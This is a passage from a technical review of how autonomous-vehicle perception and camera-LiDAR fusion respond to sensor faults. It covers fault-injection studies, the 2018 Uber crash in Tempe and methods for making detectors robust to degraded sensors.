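Every LiDAR fault caused more violations than any camera fault. Seven of the 16 camera faults, including dust, mist and a shifted camera, caused fewer than three violations.

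Turning either the camera or the LiDAR puts the two sensors out of alignment with each other, but only the turned LiDAR caused many violations. This helps answer whether the misalignment itself is the main problem, which the perception benchmarks left open. If it were, both faults should have done harm. Apollo probably takes the positions of objects from the LiDAR, so a turned LiDAR moves every object to the wrong place, while a turned camera mostly affects labels. The two faults may not have covered the same range of angles, but a difference between 0.6 and 95 is hard to explain that way.

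Tian and colleagues also tested Apollo on the corruptions from Gao and colleagues' benchmark, using the same search for harmful settings. Fog, which had lowered perception scores by far the most in the benchmark, caused only 0.3 violations. Random noise in the LiDAR points, which had lowered performance there by just 12 per cent on average, caused 41.1. Apollo's detectors differ from the seven systems in the benchmark, so the comparison is loose. Still, an engineer who had used the benchmark to decide which fault to fix first would have started with fog, which hardly affected Apollo.

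The search looked for settings that cause violations, and the researchers found considerably fewer violations when they sampled settings at random. A count of 95 therefore means that a harmful deflection exists in nearly every scenario, not that a LiDAR knocked out of position on a real road would cause a violation 95 per cent of the time. The counts also ignore severity, so a car that stops safely and never reaches its destination counts the same as one that hits a pedestrian.

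### What the Apollo results do and do not explain

The paper's explanations are less certain than its measurements. It attributes the lower violation counts for lost beams and circuit noise to gradual ageing, during which Apollo can come to rely more on other sensors. But the experiment injected faults into short scenarios rather than simulating years of wear, and the paper reports no measurements of such a shift. Lost beams also caused nearly as many violations as strong light, so any difference between ageing faults and outside interference is small.

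It also says that snow and ice build up on the lens and block much of the light, whereas mist and dust leave outlines visible. This fits the 22.6 violations caused by snow, but ice caused only 2.7, close to the 1.8 for dust.

The explanation for colour errors is more convincing because it describes what the car did. A reddish tint made Apollo mistake green traffic lights for red ones, so the car stopped and held up traffic. A yellowish tint made it mistake yellow lights for green, so it drove on when it should have stopped. LiDAR cannot correct these errors because it does not record colour.

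Tian and colleagues injected camera and LiDAR faults together to simulate conditions that affect both sensors. Strong light, which overexposes the camera and swamps the LiDAR's receiver, significantly increased the number of violations, which they attribute to both sensors losing the same part of the scene. This is a common-cause failure, and a likely one for any car driving towards a low sun. Bumpy roads, which can knock both sensors out of position, led to 95.9 violations. That is hardly more than for a turned LiDAR alone, but the maximum was 100, so there was almost no room for an increase.

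To check the simulations, the researchers reproduced some of the violations with a real car running Apollo. They covered parts of the lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, turned or moved the LiDAR by hand, and shone a bright torch at the sensors. They used cardboard boxes in place of other road users.

| Fault on the real car | Simulated violations that recurred |
|---|---|
| Partly covered lens | 60% |
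| Confetti on the lens | 62% |
| LiDAR shifted | 80% |
| LiDAR turned | 82% |
| Strong light on both sensors | 92% |

This is good evidence that the violations were not just artifacts of the simulator. But every case had already caused a violation in simulation, so the percentages, which the paper calls failure rates, only measure how often simulated violations carry over to a real car. The test could not find faults that are harmless in the simulator but dangerous on the road. The paper also reports no fault-free runs of the real car, so the physical test lacks the comparison that makes the simulated one persuasive.

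### Did the fusion method cause the crash?

FADE can attribute a violation to a sensor fault, but it does not identify which part of the software should have coped with that fault. An earlier study, Zhong, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Multi-sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, looked for crashes caused by the fusion method itself. They tested openpilot, a driver-assistance system that fuses the outputs of a camera and a radar to estimate the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead. Its default fusion method at the time was a short list of rules:

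1. If the car is moving slowly and the radar reports something close, use the closest radar object.
2. Otherwise, if the camera model is not at least 50 per cent confident that there is a vehicle ahead, report that there is none.
3. Otherwise, use the radar object that best matches the camera's, or the camera's own estimate if none matches.

In one simulated crash, a cyclist cut in from the right and was 2.9 metres ahead. The radar reading was close, at 3.9 metres, but the camera model estimated 11.8 metres, with a confidence of only 13.5 per cent. Under the second rule, the fusion module discarded the radar reading and reported an empty road, and the car drove into the cyclist. In another crash, the camera model's confidence in a car blocking the road was 49.9 per cent, just under the threshold, and the system again discarded an accurate radar reading.

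Zhong and colleagues built a tool, FusED, that searches for crashes in which the fused estimate is far from the truth although at least one sensor's estimate is close to it. They then replayed each crash with a different fusion method for the last 2.5 seconds, one that always picked the sensor closer to the truth, using the true values from the simulator. If the crash no longer happened, they attributed the crash to the original fusion method.

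This test only works if nothing else changes between the two runs. Communication delays between the simulator and openpilot had been altering the outcomes, so the researchers made the two programs exchange data in lockstep. They then repeated 100 crashes and 100 crash-free runs without changing anything, and all 200 ended as before, so one replay per crash was enough.

The researchers found more than 150 fusion errors in openpilot's default method and in a common alternative from MathWorks. The MathWorks method tracks objects over time with a Kalman filter, which updates a running estimate with each new measurement. It caused fewer crashes than the default rules, but it considered only vehicles already in the car's lane, so it ignored accurate radar readings of vehicles about to cut in. When the researchers added those vehicles, the improved method prevented 137 of 182 distinct crashes. They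 had designed it after studying crashes from the same collection, so it would probably do less well on new ones.

The replay test shows that the car had the information it needed, and that using it better would have prevented the crash. Fusion may not have been the only cause, since a more cautious planner might have prevented the same crash. A practical fusion method might still have failed, because a real car cannot determine which of its sensors is closer to the truth. The researchers had not damaged any sensor. Ordinary traffic, weather and light were enough to make one channel wrong and to make the fusion rules give it priority.

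### Injecting errors after perception

A missed car has the same immediate effect on the planner whether the cause is dirt on a sensor, a software bug or a weak detector. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) therefore bypass the sensors and alter the list of objects that perception passes to the control software.

The simulated car had to cross a road without traffic lights while five cars with right of way approached at up to 54 kilometres per hour. The study included 8,695 simulations without injected errors and 9,661 with them. Collisions occurred in roughly 1 per cent of the runs without injected errors. The table gives an odds ratio for each type of error, which is the odds of a collision with that error divided by the odds without injected errors.

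| Injected error | Odds ratio for a collision |
|---|---|
| One car missing | 5.20 |
| Blind region to the left | 4.92 |
| Directions of all cars rotated | 2.52 |
| Phantom car | 2.23 |
| Delayed information | 1.81 |
| Distances wrong by a fixed proportion | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

Many runs in the second group contained few errors or none, because the researchers activated each error with a probability of 1 to 50 per cent. The ratios therefore probably understate the effect of an error when it is present.

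The details of an error matter more than its type. Rotating the cars' perceived positions by 25 degrees to the right gave an odds ratio of 7.23 for collisions, but the same rotation to the left made no significant difference. Errors involving the first crossing car gave a ratio of 6.09, while errors involving the third gave 0.24, so collisions became rarer. Perhaps the false information led the self-driving car to choose a safer gap in the traffic. These errors would all lower a detection score by about the same amount.

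The study's result for distance to other cars is harder to accept. Nascimento and colleagues report that injected errors reduced the average minimum distance from 8.62 to 7.02 metres. But the reduction was 1.62 metres when the probability of an error was 1 per cent and only slightly larger, 1.77 metres, when it was 50 per cent. In half of the conditions, the software decided once per run whether to inject an error, so at 1 per cent nearly all of those runs contained no errors and should have looked like fault-free runs. Something other than the injected errors probably differed between the runs with error injection and the fault-free runs. Strictly paired runs prevent this kind of problem. The collision results are more credible, because the odds of a collision were no higher than normal at 1 and 5 per cent and then rose steadily to 8.53 times normal at 50 per cent.

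### Duration, timing and speed

A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of v² / 2a to stop. Without braking, it would cover that distance in v / 2a seconds, so it must start braking at least that long before the collision would occur. At a braking rate of 5 m/s², that is one second at 10 metres per second and two seconds at 20 metres per second.

Suppose a vehicle's detector misses a stationary car for half a second and finds it again 1.5 seconds before impact. At 10 metres per second, the vehicle can still stop, with half a second to spare before it must brake. At 20 metres per second, it has 30 metres left but needs 40 to stop, so it hits the car at 10 metres per second. If the same error had ended five seconds before impact, it would have been harmless at either speed.

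Errors that delay detection can be as serious as complete misses. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) identify both delays and errors as consequences of bad weather and hidden objects. In the intersection experiment, a delay of 0.29 seconds did not significantly change the odds of a collision, while a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled them. A car at 54 kilometres per hour travels 4.4 metres during the shorter delay and 8.7 metres during the longer one. The average minimum distance in the fault-free runs was 8.6 metres, so the longer delay was enough to use up the usual safety margin.

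Duration also had an effect, with an odds ratio of 2.34 for intermittent errors and 3.86 for errors that lasted the whole run. When an error is intermittent, the control software receives correct information some of the time and can revise its plan. Zhong and colleagues found that distance mattered in openpilot. A wrong estimate of the distance to the vehicle ahead typically did no harm when that vehicle was very far away, and some crash-free runs contained as many fusion errors as the runs that crashed.

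### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, had one LiDAR, eight radars and ten cameras. No sensor input was corrupted in this crash. The road was dry and lit, technicians had calibrated the sensors five days earlier, and the system reported no sensor failures during the trip, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. (The NTSB is the US National Transportation Safety Board.)

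The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles per hour. The system tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from LiDAR) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
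| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |

The software normally predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal that depended on its class. For example, it gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, so it treated a woman walking across the road as a new object with no known motion. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to predict her path, the assigned goal led it to predict that she would move along the lane rather than across it.

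At a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, she would have moved about 5 metres sideways between the first LiDAR detection and the 1.5-second mark. The sensors had recorded that movement, and a tracker that kept her positions regardless of how the system labelled her could have calculated that she was about to enter the car's path.

The system recognised the danger too late to stop the car before impact. It could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to build up. From 45 miles per hour (20.1 m/s), the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so braking had to begin 2.1 seconds before impact. Smart Cities Dive reports that the system recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. At 25 miles per hour, under the same limits, the car could have started braking as late as 1.4 or 1.5 seconds before impact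 and still stopped in time.

Two other design decisions made the delay worse. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If maximum braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software sounded a warning and slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking. The car was still travelling at 39 miles per hour when it hit her.

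The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It lists Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. An attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But the software also failed to act, although it had detected an object for more than five seconds. After the crash, Uber changed how the system combines sensor data and uses tracking history. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

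### Systems that plan directly from sensor data

Many newer driving systems are end-to-end, meaning engineers train the whole chain from sensor data to planned path together. The planner may not rely on a separate list of objects, and errors are harder to trace. The University of Waterloo thesis *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation* tested two end-to-end models, UniAD and ST-P3, under 24 conditions. When cameras failed, UniAD detected nothing while ST-P3 produced many false detections, so the two systems would need different safeguards against the same fault.

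*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) studied Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter model that plans the next 6.4 seconds of driving and explains its plan in words. Its inputs are camera images and the car's recent motion, so the results concern camera faults rather than sensor fusion. The researchers, both at NVIDIA, ran the model on 1,996 recorded scenarios with clean images and then with eight kinds of degraded image. Path error is the average distance between the planned path and the path the car took in the recording.

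| Images | Path error (m) | Stated reason changed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.00 | – |
| Noise, weakest setting | 2.01 | 18.1% |
| Noise, second setting | 2.07 | 35.0% |
| Noise, third setting | 2.16 | 45.4% |
| Noise, strongest setting | 2.30 | 52.7% |
| Darkened | 2.06 | 39.0% |
| Brightened | 2.06 | 31.9% |
| Light fog | 2.06 | 16.9% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 | 33.8% |

The average error rose by at most 15 per cent, but individual plans changed more than that figure suggests. The new path deviated from the clean one by an average of 4.1 metres when the stated reason stayed the same and 21.8 metres when it changed.

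These deviations are less alarming than they sound, because the paper's formula combines the differences at all 64 points of a path into one number, the square root of the sum of their squares. The result cannot be a typical distance between the two paths. Each path is about 2 metres from the recorded one, so they can be no more than about 4 metres apart on average, yet the mean deviation over all cases was about 10. Dividing by √64, or 8, gives a typical distance of 2.7 metres when the reason changed, which is still most of a lane's width, and 0.5 metres when it did not. The paper's threshold for an unsafe deviation, 5 metres, corresponds to about 0.6 metres per point. The paper describes such a deviation as enough to cross several lanes at highway speed, but few plans that only just exceed the threshold would do so.

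Path errors rose most when the car had to obey a signal or follow another vehicle, by up to 0.36 and 0.34 metres respectively. Vehicle-following had been the model's best category on clean images. In one example, the model's plan with clean images was to keep its distance from the vehicle directly ahead. With heavy noise added, its plan was to continue in its lane, with the explanation that nothing needed attention. Such explanations were worded as confidently as those for clean images, so a passenger or engineer who read only the explanation would have had no hint that the images were bad.

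Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that the link between changed reasons and changed paths is a correlation. Bad images may alter both without one causing the other. They counted any change of wording as a changed reason, but report that nearly all the changes involved a different action or object. The model also chooses its words partly at random. Using the same random seed for both runs makes them repeatable, but a tiny change in the image can still change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. Testing the model on clean images with small, harmless edits would show how much of the 18 per cent under the weakest noise comes from this. All the tests used recorded driving, so they do not show whether the car would have corrected its path a moment later or drifted further off.

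When the model's stated reason changes, the original reason may already have been wrong. *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (2026) examined 300 outputs of the same model and found that the stated reasons matched the scene in only 42.5 per cent of them.

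## Can training and design make fusion tolerate a bad sensor?

Clean data gives a fusion module no practice with a bad sensor, so the most direct remedy is to corrupt some of the training data. In 2019, Kim and Ghosh turned their analysis of the linear model into a training method for real detectors. It minimises the loss from the worst single fault:

L = maxᵢ ℓ( y, f(x₁, …, xᵢ + εᵢ, …, xₙ) )

Here ℓ is the detector's ordinary loss, y is the correct answer, and εᵢ is noise added to source i alone. Training alternates between clean and corrupted steps. In a corrupted step, the program adds noise to the camera data alone and computes the loss, then does the same for the LiDAR data alone. It updates the weights to reduce whichever loss is larger. If the camera fault gives a loss of 1.2 and the LiDAR fault gives 3.0, only the LiDAR fault affects that update. With two sensors, such a step takes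 three forward passes instead of one. A version that needs less computation skips the comparison and corrupts the sensors in turn.

Kim and Ghosh tested both versions on AVOD, a camera-LiDAR detector, using cars in the KITTI dataset. The "worst fault" columns give the lower of two AP scores, one with noise in the images and one with noise in the LiDAR points.

| Training data | Clean, easy cars | Clean, moderate cars | Worst fault, easy cars | Worst fault, moderate cars |
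|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 76.4 | 72.7 | 47.4 | 41.8 |
| Noise in both sensors at once | 76.0 | 66.7 | 61.5 | 52.7 |
| Noise in one sensor, worst loss | 76.3 | 67.1 | 71.7 | 62.1 |
| Noise in one sensor, in turn | 77.5 | 67.6 | 71.7 | 57.6 |

For easy cars, worst-loss training raised the score under the worst fault by 24 points and left the clean score almost unchanged. The gap between the two single-fault scores shrank from 26.7 points to 3.7, so the detector depended less on one sensor.

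The clean score for moderate cars fell by 5.6 points, but part of that drop may come from how the score is calculated. KITTI's hard category includes the moderate cars, and its clean score fell by only 0.4 points.

The advantage of worst-loss training also depends on the fusion layer. AVOD averages the camera and LiDAR features. When Kim and Ghosh replaced the average with a layer that learns which channels to mix, the worst-fault score for easy cars was already 62.0 after clean training. Training with noise in both sensors at once raised it to 74.2, compared with 68.2 for worst-loss training, although worst-loss training still did better on moderate cars. In all these tests, the detectors faced the same kind of noise they had trained on.

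### Leaving a sensor out

Modality dropout removes all of one sensor's data from some training examples. Unlike training with noise, it doesn't require a model of how snow or a damaged lens changes the data.

*SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) makes a simple change to BEVFusion. It gives the camera and LiDAR grids the same number of channels and averages them instead of stacking them. If one sensor is missing, the model uses the other sensor's grid alone, so the later layers always receive an array of the same size. These layers are trained on a shuffled mixture of three versions of each example, with both sensors, LiDAR only and camera only, while the encoders stay frozen.

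With LiDAR alone, mAP rose from 56.4 to 64.5. With cameras alone, it rose from 1.1 to 20.0, but this was still well below the 35.0 of UniBEV, another detector designed for missing sensors.

The gain under corruption was much smaller. Essl and colleagues tested five kinds of corruption, including fog, lost LiDAR beams and misalignment, at three strengths each. The average robustness ratio rose from 0.749 to 0.768, but the average score (NDS) rose only from 0.527 to 0.532. A version that takes the larger of the two values in each cell, instead of their average, reached an NDS of 0.538 but had a lower ratio, 0.759, presumably because its clean score was higher.

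This difference between missing and corrupted data follows from the design. The detector leaves a missing sensor out of the average, but it gives bad data equal weight unless another part of the system has recognised the fault and switched the sensor off.

### A path around the fusion step

Gao and colleagues changed how information flows through two older detectors, CLOCs and FConv. In CLOCs, they added the shortcut that lets confident LiDAR boxes bypass the fusion step. FConv relies on image boxes to guide its search, so it needed another source of boxes for when the camera detector finds nothing. To supply them, they projected the LiDAR points onto a flat front view and trained a second detector to find cars there.

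| Camera signal lost | Gain in robustness ratio, CLOCs | Gain in robustness ratio, FConv |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| 25% | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| 75% | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The two changes let the systems tolerate losing the camera, but neither helped when LiDAR data was missing. Both new paths carry only LiDAR information. A similar path for the camera would be harder to build, because the camera detector in CLOCs outputs flat boxes with no depth.

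A bypass also loosens the rule that the two sensors must agree, so it can let through more false alarms. Letting only high-confidence boxes through the bypass limits this risk. The bypass might also help when the LiDAR is rotated out of alignment, which leaves correct boxes unmatched, but Gao and colleagues did not repeat their misalignment tests on the repaired systems.

### An expert for each object

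A bypass is a fixed path. MoME, the detector introduced by Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*, chooses a path for each candidate object:

1. The encoders produce camera and LiDAR features, and a set of object queries marks the places to examine.
2. For each query, a small network called a router examines the features near that place, in a window of 5 × 5 LiDAR cells and 15 × 15 image positions.
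3. The router sends the query to one of three decoders, or experts, which use LiDAR features, camera features or both.
4. The chosen expert outputs the box.

Park and colleagues train the experts on clean data and freeze them. They then train the router with modality dropout, removing the LiDAR in a third of the examples and the cameras in another third. The router should choose the camera expert when the LiDAR is missing, the LiDAR expert when the cameras are missing, and the joint expert otherwise.

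Park and colleagues tried running all three experts on every query and keeping the most confident answer, instead of using a router. This scored only 33.4 mAP on clean data, because the experts' confidence values are not comparable. With the router, MoME scored 50.6 when the LiDAR's view was limited to 120 degrees, compared with 43.9 for CMT, the detector its design is based on. Without any LiDAR data, MoME scored 42.5 and CMT scored 38.3.

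Park and colleagues also counted where the router sent the queries.

| Condition | Joint expert | LiDAR expert | Camera expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| No LiDAR | 8% | 0% | 92% |
| No cameras | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| LiDAR view of 120° | 38% | 0% | 62% |
| Mud on the lenses | 81% | 15% | 4% |
| Simulated fog | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Simulated snow | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| Real night scenes | 99% | 0% | 1% |

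The router handles missing data well. When the LiDAR covers only 120 degrees, two thirds of the circle has no LiDAR data, and the router sends 62 per cent of the queries to the camera expert, although it never trained on a partial view. Inside the missing sector, the data looks the same as when the whole LiDAR is gone. But in fog and snow, the router behaves almost the same as it does on clean data. MoME scored slightly higher than CMT in simulated fog, 67.9 against 66.3, but the routing can hardly explain this, because 99 per cent of the queries went to the joint expert.

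### Separating what the sensors share

In Kim and Ghosh's linear model, both sensors observe a shared component. Nobody can identify that component directly in a real image, so Ding and colleagues train a network to extract it. A shared encoder processes the camera grid and the LiDAR grid, and a loss term penalises differences between its two outputs. Separate encoders extract the features specific to each sensor, and another loss term discourages overlap between these and the shared features.

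An encoder could satisfy both terms by always outputting zeros. To prevent this, Ding and colleagues add a temporary detection head during training, which must find objects using only the shared features. Without the head, the model kept an average of 74.2 per cent of its accuracy under corruption, less than the 77.4 per cent kept by unmodified BEVFusion. Adding the head raised the model's average to 78.2 per cent.

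The shared features then fill gaps in each sensor's own features, and three experts process the results. Instead of choosing one expert, the network mixes their outputs:

F = w_C · F_C + w_L · F_L + w_CL · F_CL

A small network computes the weights from the current data, and they add up to one. Ding and colleagues trained the complete design only on clean data, but it kept 81.7 per cent of its clean accuracy on average. With a single LiDAR beam left, it scored 22.8 mAP, about twice BEVFusion's 11.3. But a camera-only version of BEVFusion scores 35.6, so the improved detector would have done better without the LiDAR. With a 180-degree LiDAR view, the complete design scored 36.9, about the same as the cameras alone.

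### Weighting each sensor by its reliability

The earlier weighted average of two distances, with expected errors of 0.5 metres for the LiDAR and 2 metres for the camera, let through 4.7 metres of a 5-metre LiDAR error. If the system recognises that the LiDAR's typical error is now 5 metres, the LiDAR's weight falls from 0.94 to

(1 / 5²) / (1 / 5² + 1 / 2²) = 0.04 / 0.29 ≈ 0.14

and only 0.7 metres of the error remains. The reported standard deviation also rises from 0.49 to about 1.9 metres, so the planner can allow for the greater uncertainty.

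Reliability weighting depends on accurate estimates of each sensor's error. If the system detects that the readings disagree but attributes the disagreement to the camera, it might raise the camera's expected error to 5 metres instead. The LiDAR's weight then rises to 0.99, and the fused error grows to 4.95 metres.

UP-Fuse, the segmentation model that reduces the influence of unreliable camera features, estimates their reliability from how much internal representations diverge. It has no equivalent protection against a bad LiDAR. Mohan reports that UP-Fuse runs six times faster than IAL, the strongest of the older models it was compared with.

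MoME's router is also a reliability estimate, and severe darkness can make it wrong. In their 2026 paper on feature leakage, Dong and colleagues tested the router with very dark simulated images and with no images.

| Condition | MoME (mAP) | BEVFusion (mAP) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 72.1 | 69.2 |
| All six cameras missing | 63.8 | 62.6 |
| Simulated rain on the lenses | 50.7 | 60.0 |
| Very dark images | 44.6 | 58.8 |

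MoME would have scored 19 points higher in the dark with its cameras switched off. Its LiDAR expert could have processed every query, as it does when the cameras are missing, but the router had trained only on images being present or absent, and very dark images are still present. The same explanation fits MoME's low score under LiDAR crosstalk.

Real darkness may be less harmful than this simulation. On real night scenes from nuScenes, MoME scored 43.0 and CMT 42.8, while a LiDAR-only version of TransFusion scored 37.5. The night images probably still contained useful information, in which case it made sense for the router to keep using the joint expert. But MoME's 0.2-point lead over CMT is too small to suggest that routing helped at night.

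### Repairing a finished detector

All the architectural changes so far involve retraining at least part of the detector. A company that has already tested a detector may prefer to leave it alone and add a small module. Boundary Feature Repair (BFR), published by Thai and colleagues in September 2026, corrects features after the encoders have produced them and before the fusion module uses them. For the camera features C, the correction is

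C′ = C + γ · R(C)

R is a small network of three convolutions, and γ contains one learned number per channel. For the LiDAR features B at position u, BFR computes several alternative versions B_e from the same scan and mixes in their differences from the original:

B′(u) = B(u) + γ · Σ_e w_e(u) · (B_e(u) − B(u))

The weights w_e(u) can vary by location, so the module can change the features in one area and leave them almost untouched in another. All values of γ start at zero, so the detector initially behaves exactly as it did before. Training on corrupted data then changes only the repair modules, using the detector's ordinary loss. BFR therefore learns corrections that help this particular fusion module, even if they do not restore the clean features.

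In the earlier example of a fused grid cell, the camera contributed +3, a corrupted LiDAR contributed −4, and the negative sum became 0. If BFR changes the LiDAR features so that they contribute −1, the sum is +2. BFR can therefore preserve the camera's evidence without restoring the healthy LiDAR's contribution of +2.

Thai and colleagues tested BFR on the detector Focals Conv-F with all 20 corruptions of their KITTI-C test at five strengths.

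| | Original | Camera repair | LiDAR repair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean AP | 85.92 | 85.84 | 86.17 | 86.02 |
| Average corrupted AP | 73.65 | 76.39 | 74.48 | 77.01 |
| RCE | 14.29% | 11.00% | 13.57% | 10.46% |
| AP in snow | 34.56 | 54.65 | 38.77 | 54.70 |
| AP with moving objects | 28.20 | 28.52 | 29.23 | 29.16 |

Together, the two repairs cut the detector's loss of accuracy by about a quarter. Snow, rain and fog account for more than four fifths of the total gain, so the average is a poor guide to how much the repairs help with other faults. Repairing the camera features alone produced nearly all of the improvement in snow, which suggests that bad camera features had caused much of the damage. RoboFusion-L, a detector designed for robustness from the start, still does better, with an RCE of about 7 per cent. On another detector, MVX-Net, camera repair alone reduced the RCE from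 14.07 to 11.92 per cent.

The gain was smaller on nuScenes-R, a benchmark of sensor failures such as missing beams and blocked lenses. When Thai and colleagues added BFR to MoME, the average robustness ratio rose from 80.1 to 81.4 per cent. Average mAP under the six failures increased only from 57.03 to 57.49, while clean mAP fell from 71.19 to 70.65. About half of the rise in the ratio comes from the lower clean score. If the clean score had stayed the same, the ratio would have reached about 80.8 per cent.

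BFR helped most when the LiDAR's view was limited, adding 2.3 points, and slightly reduced the score when the LiDAR was missing completely. Thai and colleagues conclude that BFR can use evidence that remains in the data but cannot replace an absent sensor. BFR also raised MoME's score under crosstalk from 10.8 to 16.3, still far below the 42.1 that the repaired detector gets with no LiDAR data.

### Correcting the fused grid instead

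Dong and colleagues place their Post Fusion Stabilizer between the fusion module and the detection head. It adjusts the overall statistics of the fused grid, estimates a reliability for each cell, and adds corrections where reliability is low. The detector stays frozen. On BEVFusion, the module raised mAP from 58.8 to 63.2 in very dark images, and from 12.1 to 17.5 when seven of every eight LiDAR beams were missing. The latter score is still only half of what a camera-only version achieves. The paper's larger gains in NDS are doubtful because it reports a clean NDS of only 59.7 for unmodified BEVFusion, while Ding and colleagues measured 71.4.

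The way the reliability map learns creates a blind spot. During training, the correct value for a cell is

reliability = min( points in the corrupted scan / points in the clean scan, 1 )

A cell that keeps 4 of its 10 points gets a value of 0.4. If crosstalk instead adds 5 false points to the original 10, the ratio is 1.5, which the formula caps at 1, meaning fully reliable. A cell that was empty in the clean scan also gets a 1, however many false points appear in it. The formula can therefore train the map to detect missing points, but not false ones.

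### Filling in missing frames

When a sensor drops out for a moment, there are no current features to repair, so *ModalPatch* (Li, Ma and Li, 2026) predicts them from earlier frames. It stores the features of the last six frames, estimates how they have changed, and adds that change to the most recent ones. It also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction and lets the camera and LiDAR features correct each other, giving uncertain predictions less influence. The detector's weights stay fixed.

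In the tests, each sensor independently had a 10, 30 or 50 per cent chance of delivering nothing in each frame. At 30 per cent, data from both sensors is missing in 9 per cent of frames, which SB-BEVFusion and MoME cannot handle because they need at least one working sensor. The table gives mAP.

| Detector | No data lost | 30% lost | 30% lost, with ModalPatch | 50% lost | 50% lost, with ModalPatch |
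|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 68.7 | 43.3 | 50.6 | 27.7 | 31.4 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 48.9 | 56.6 | 35.5 | 46.3 |
| CMT | 70.1 | 42.9 | 58.8 | 27.2 | 44.2 |

Most of the benefit comes from the prediction step. For CMT at 50 per cent, prediction alone raised mAP from 27.2 to 40.5. The exchange between sensors added another 3.8 points, about 1 of which came from the uncertainty estimate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the module helps less if the detector works poorly with a single sensor.

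The test is also easier than many real failures. Frames are lost independently of one another, so long outages are rare. At a 30 per cent loss rate, only about one outage in 50,000 lasts ten frames or more. A broken cable can cut off a sensor for the rest of the trip, and ModalPatch would then have to base new predictions on its own earlier ones. If both sensors drop out and a pedestrian then steps out from behind a van, predictions from old features cannot show that pedestrian.

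ModalPatch and BFR handle different faults. ModalPatch acts only when a sensor delivers no data. If snow corrupts the LiDAR data, the module treats the LiDAR as available, passes its features on unchanged and stores them for later predictions. BFR corrects features in the current frame but stores no past features that could replace those of a missing sensor. A car could use both modules, but the combination would need its own test, since each was trained with an otherwise unmodified detector.

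### Faults that training left out

Ding and colleagues tested their network and an older robust detector, MetaBEV, with a narrowed LiDAR view, both after clean training and after training that included narrowed views. From their results, we can roughly compare the effect of a better design with that of training on the fault being tested. The table gives mAP.

| Detector and LiDAR view | Trained on clean data | Trained with narrowed views |
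|---|---|---|
| MetaBEV, 180° | 31.9 | 47.8 |
| Ding and colleagues, 180° | 36.9 | 49.6 |
| MetaBEV, 120° | 23.3 | 42.7 |
| Ding and colleagues, 120° | 29.6 | 45.2 |

Training on the fault adds 13 to 19 points, compared with 2 to 6 from the newer design. Training is therefore the better option for a fault that engineers can foresee and simulate well. Design matters more for faults left out of training, but there is little evidence about those, because most of the other methods were trained on faults that resemble the ones in their tests. The Post Fusion Stabilizer, for instance, was trained on the same eight corruptions that make up its main test. Dong and colleagues also tested it in simulated fog, which was not one of the eight, and report a rise from 54.1 to 67.9 mAP. The lower figure appears to be BEVFusion's published score rather than a new run, so the two tests may have used different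 settings.

Some of these remedies leave out misalignment, which may be the fault that matters most on the road. In the fault-injection tests on Apollo, a turned LiDAR caused more violations than any other single-sensor fault. BFR assumes that calibration is still correct, and Ding and colleagues did not test misalignment. The Post Fusion Stabilizer was trained on it, and added 4.9 points to UniBEV's score but raised BEVFusion's only from 46.8 to 47.5.

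Ding and colleagues' network also does better than BEVFusion when both sensors are degraded, but except in fog the margin is small.

| Heavy corruption of both sensors | BEVFusion (mAP) | Ding and colleagues (mAP) | Points lost from clean, BEVFusion | Points lost from clean, Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 58.9 | 63.9 | 9.6 | 5.6 |
| Snow | 56.4 | 58.4 | 12.1 | 11.1 |
| Motion blur | 50.8 | 52.8 | 17.7 | 16.7 |

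In snow and motion blur, half of the two-point advantage was already there on clean data. The network still loses more when both sensors are faulty than the sum of what it loses when each is faulty alone. In motion blur, for example, it loses 4.6 points with bad images, 7.6 with bad LiDAR data, and 16.7 with both.

### The price in clean accuracy and time

Most of the newer methods do not require a large loss of accuracy on clean inputs, though an engineer might accept one in exchange for safety in snow.

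| Method | Clean mAP before | Clean mAP after | Effect on running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoME, compared with CMT | 70.3 | 71.2 | 270 to 274 ms per frame |
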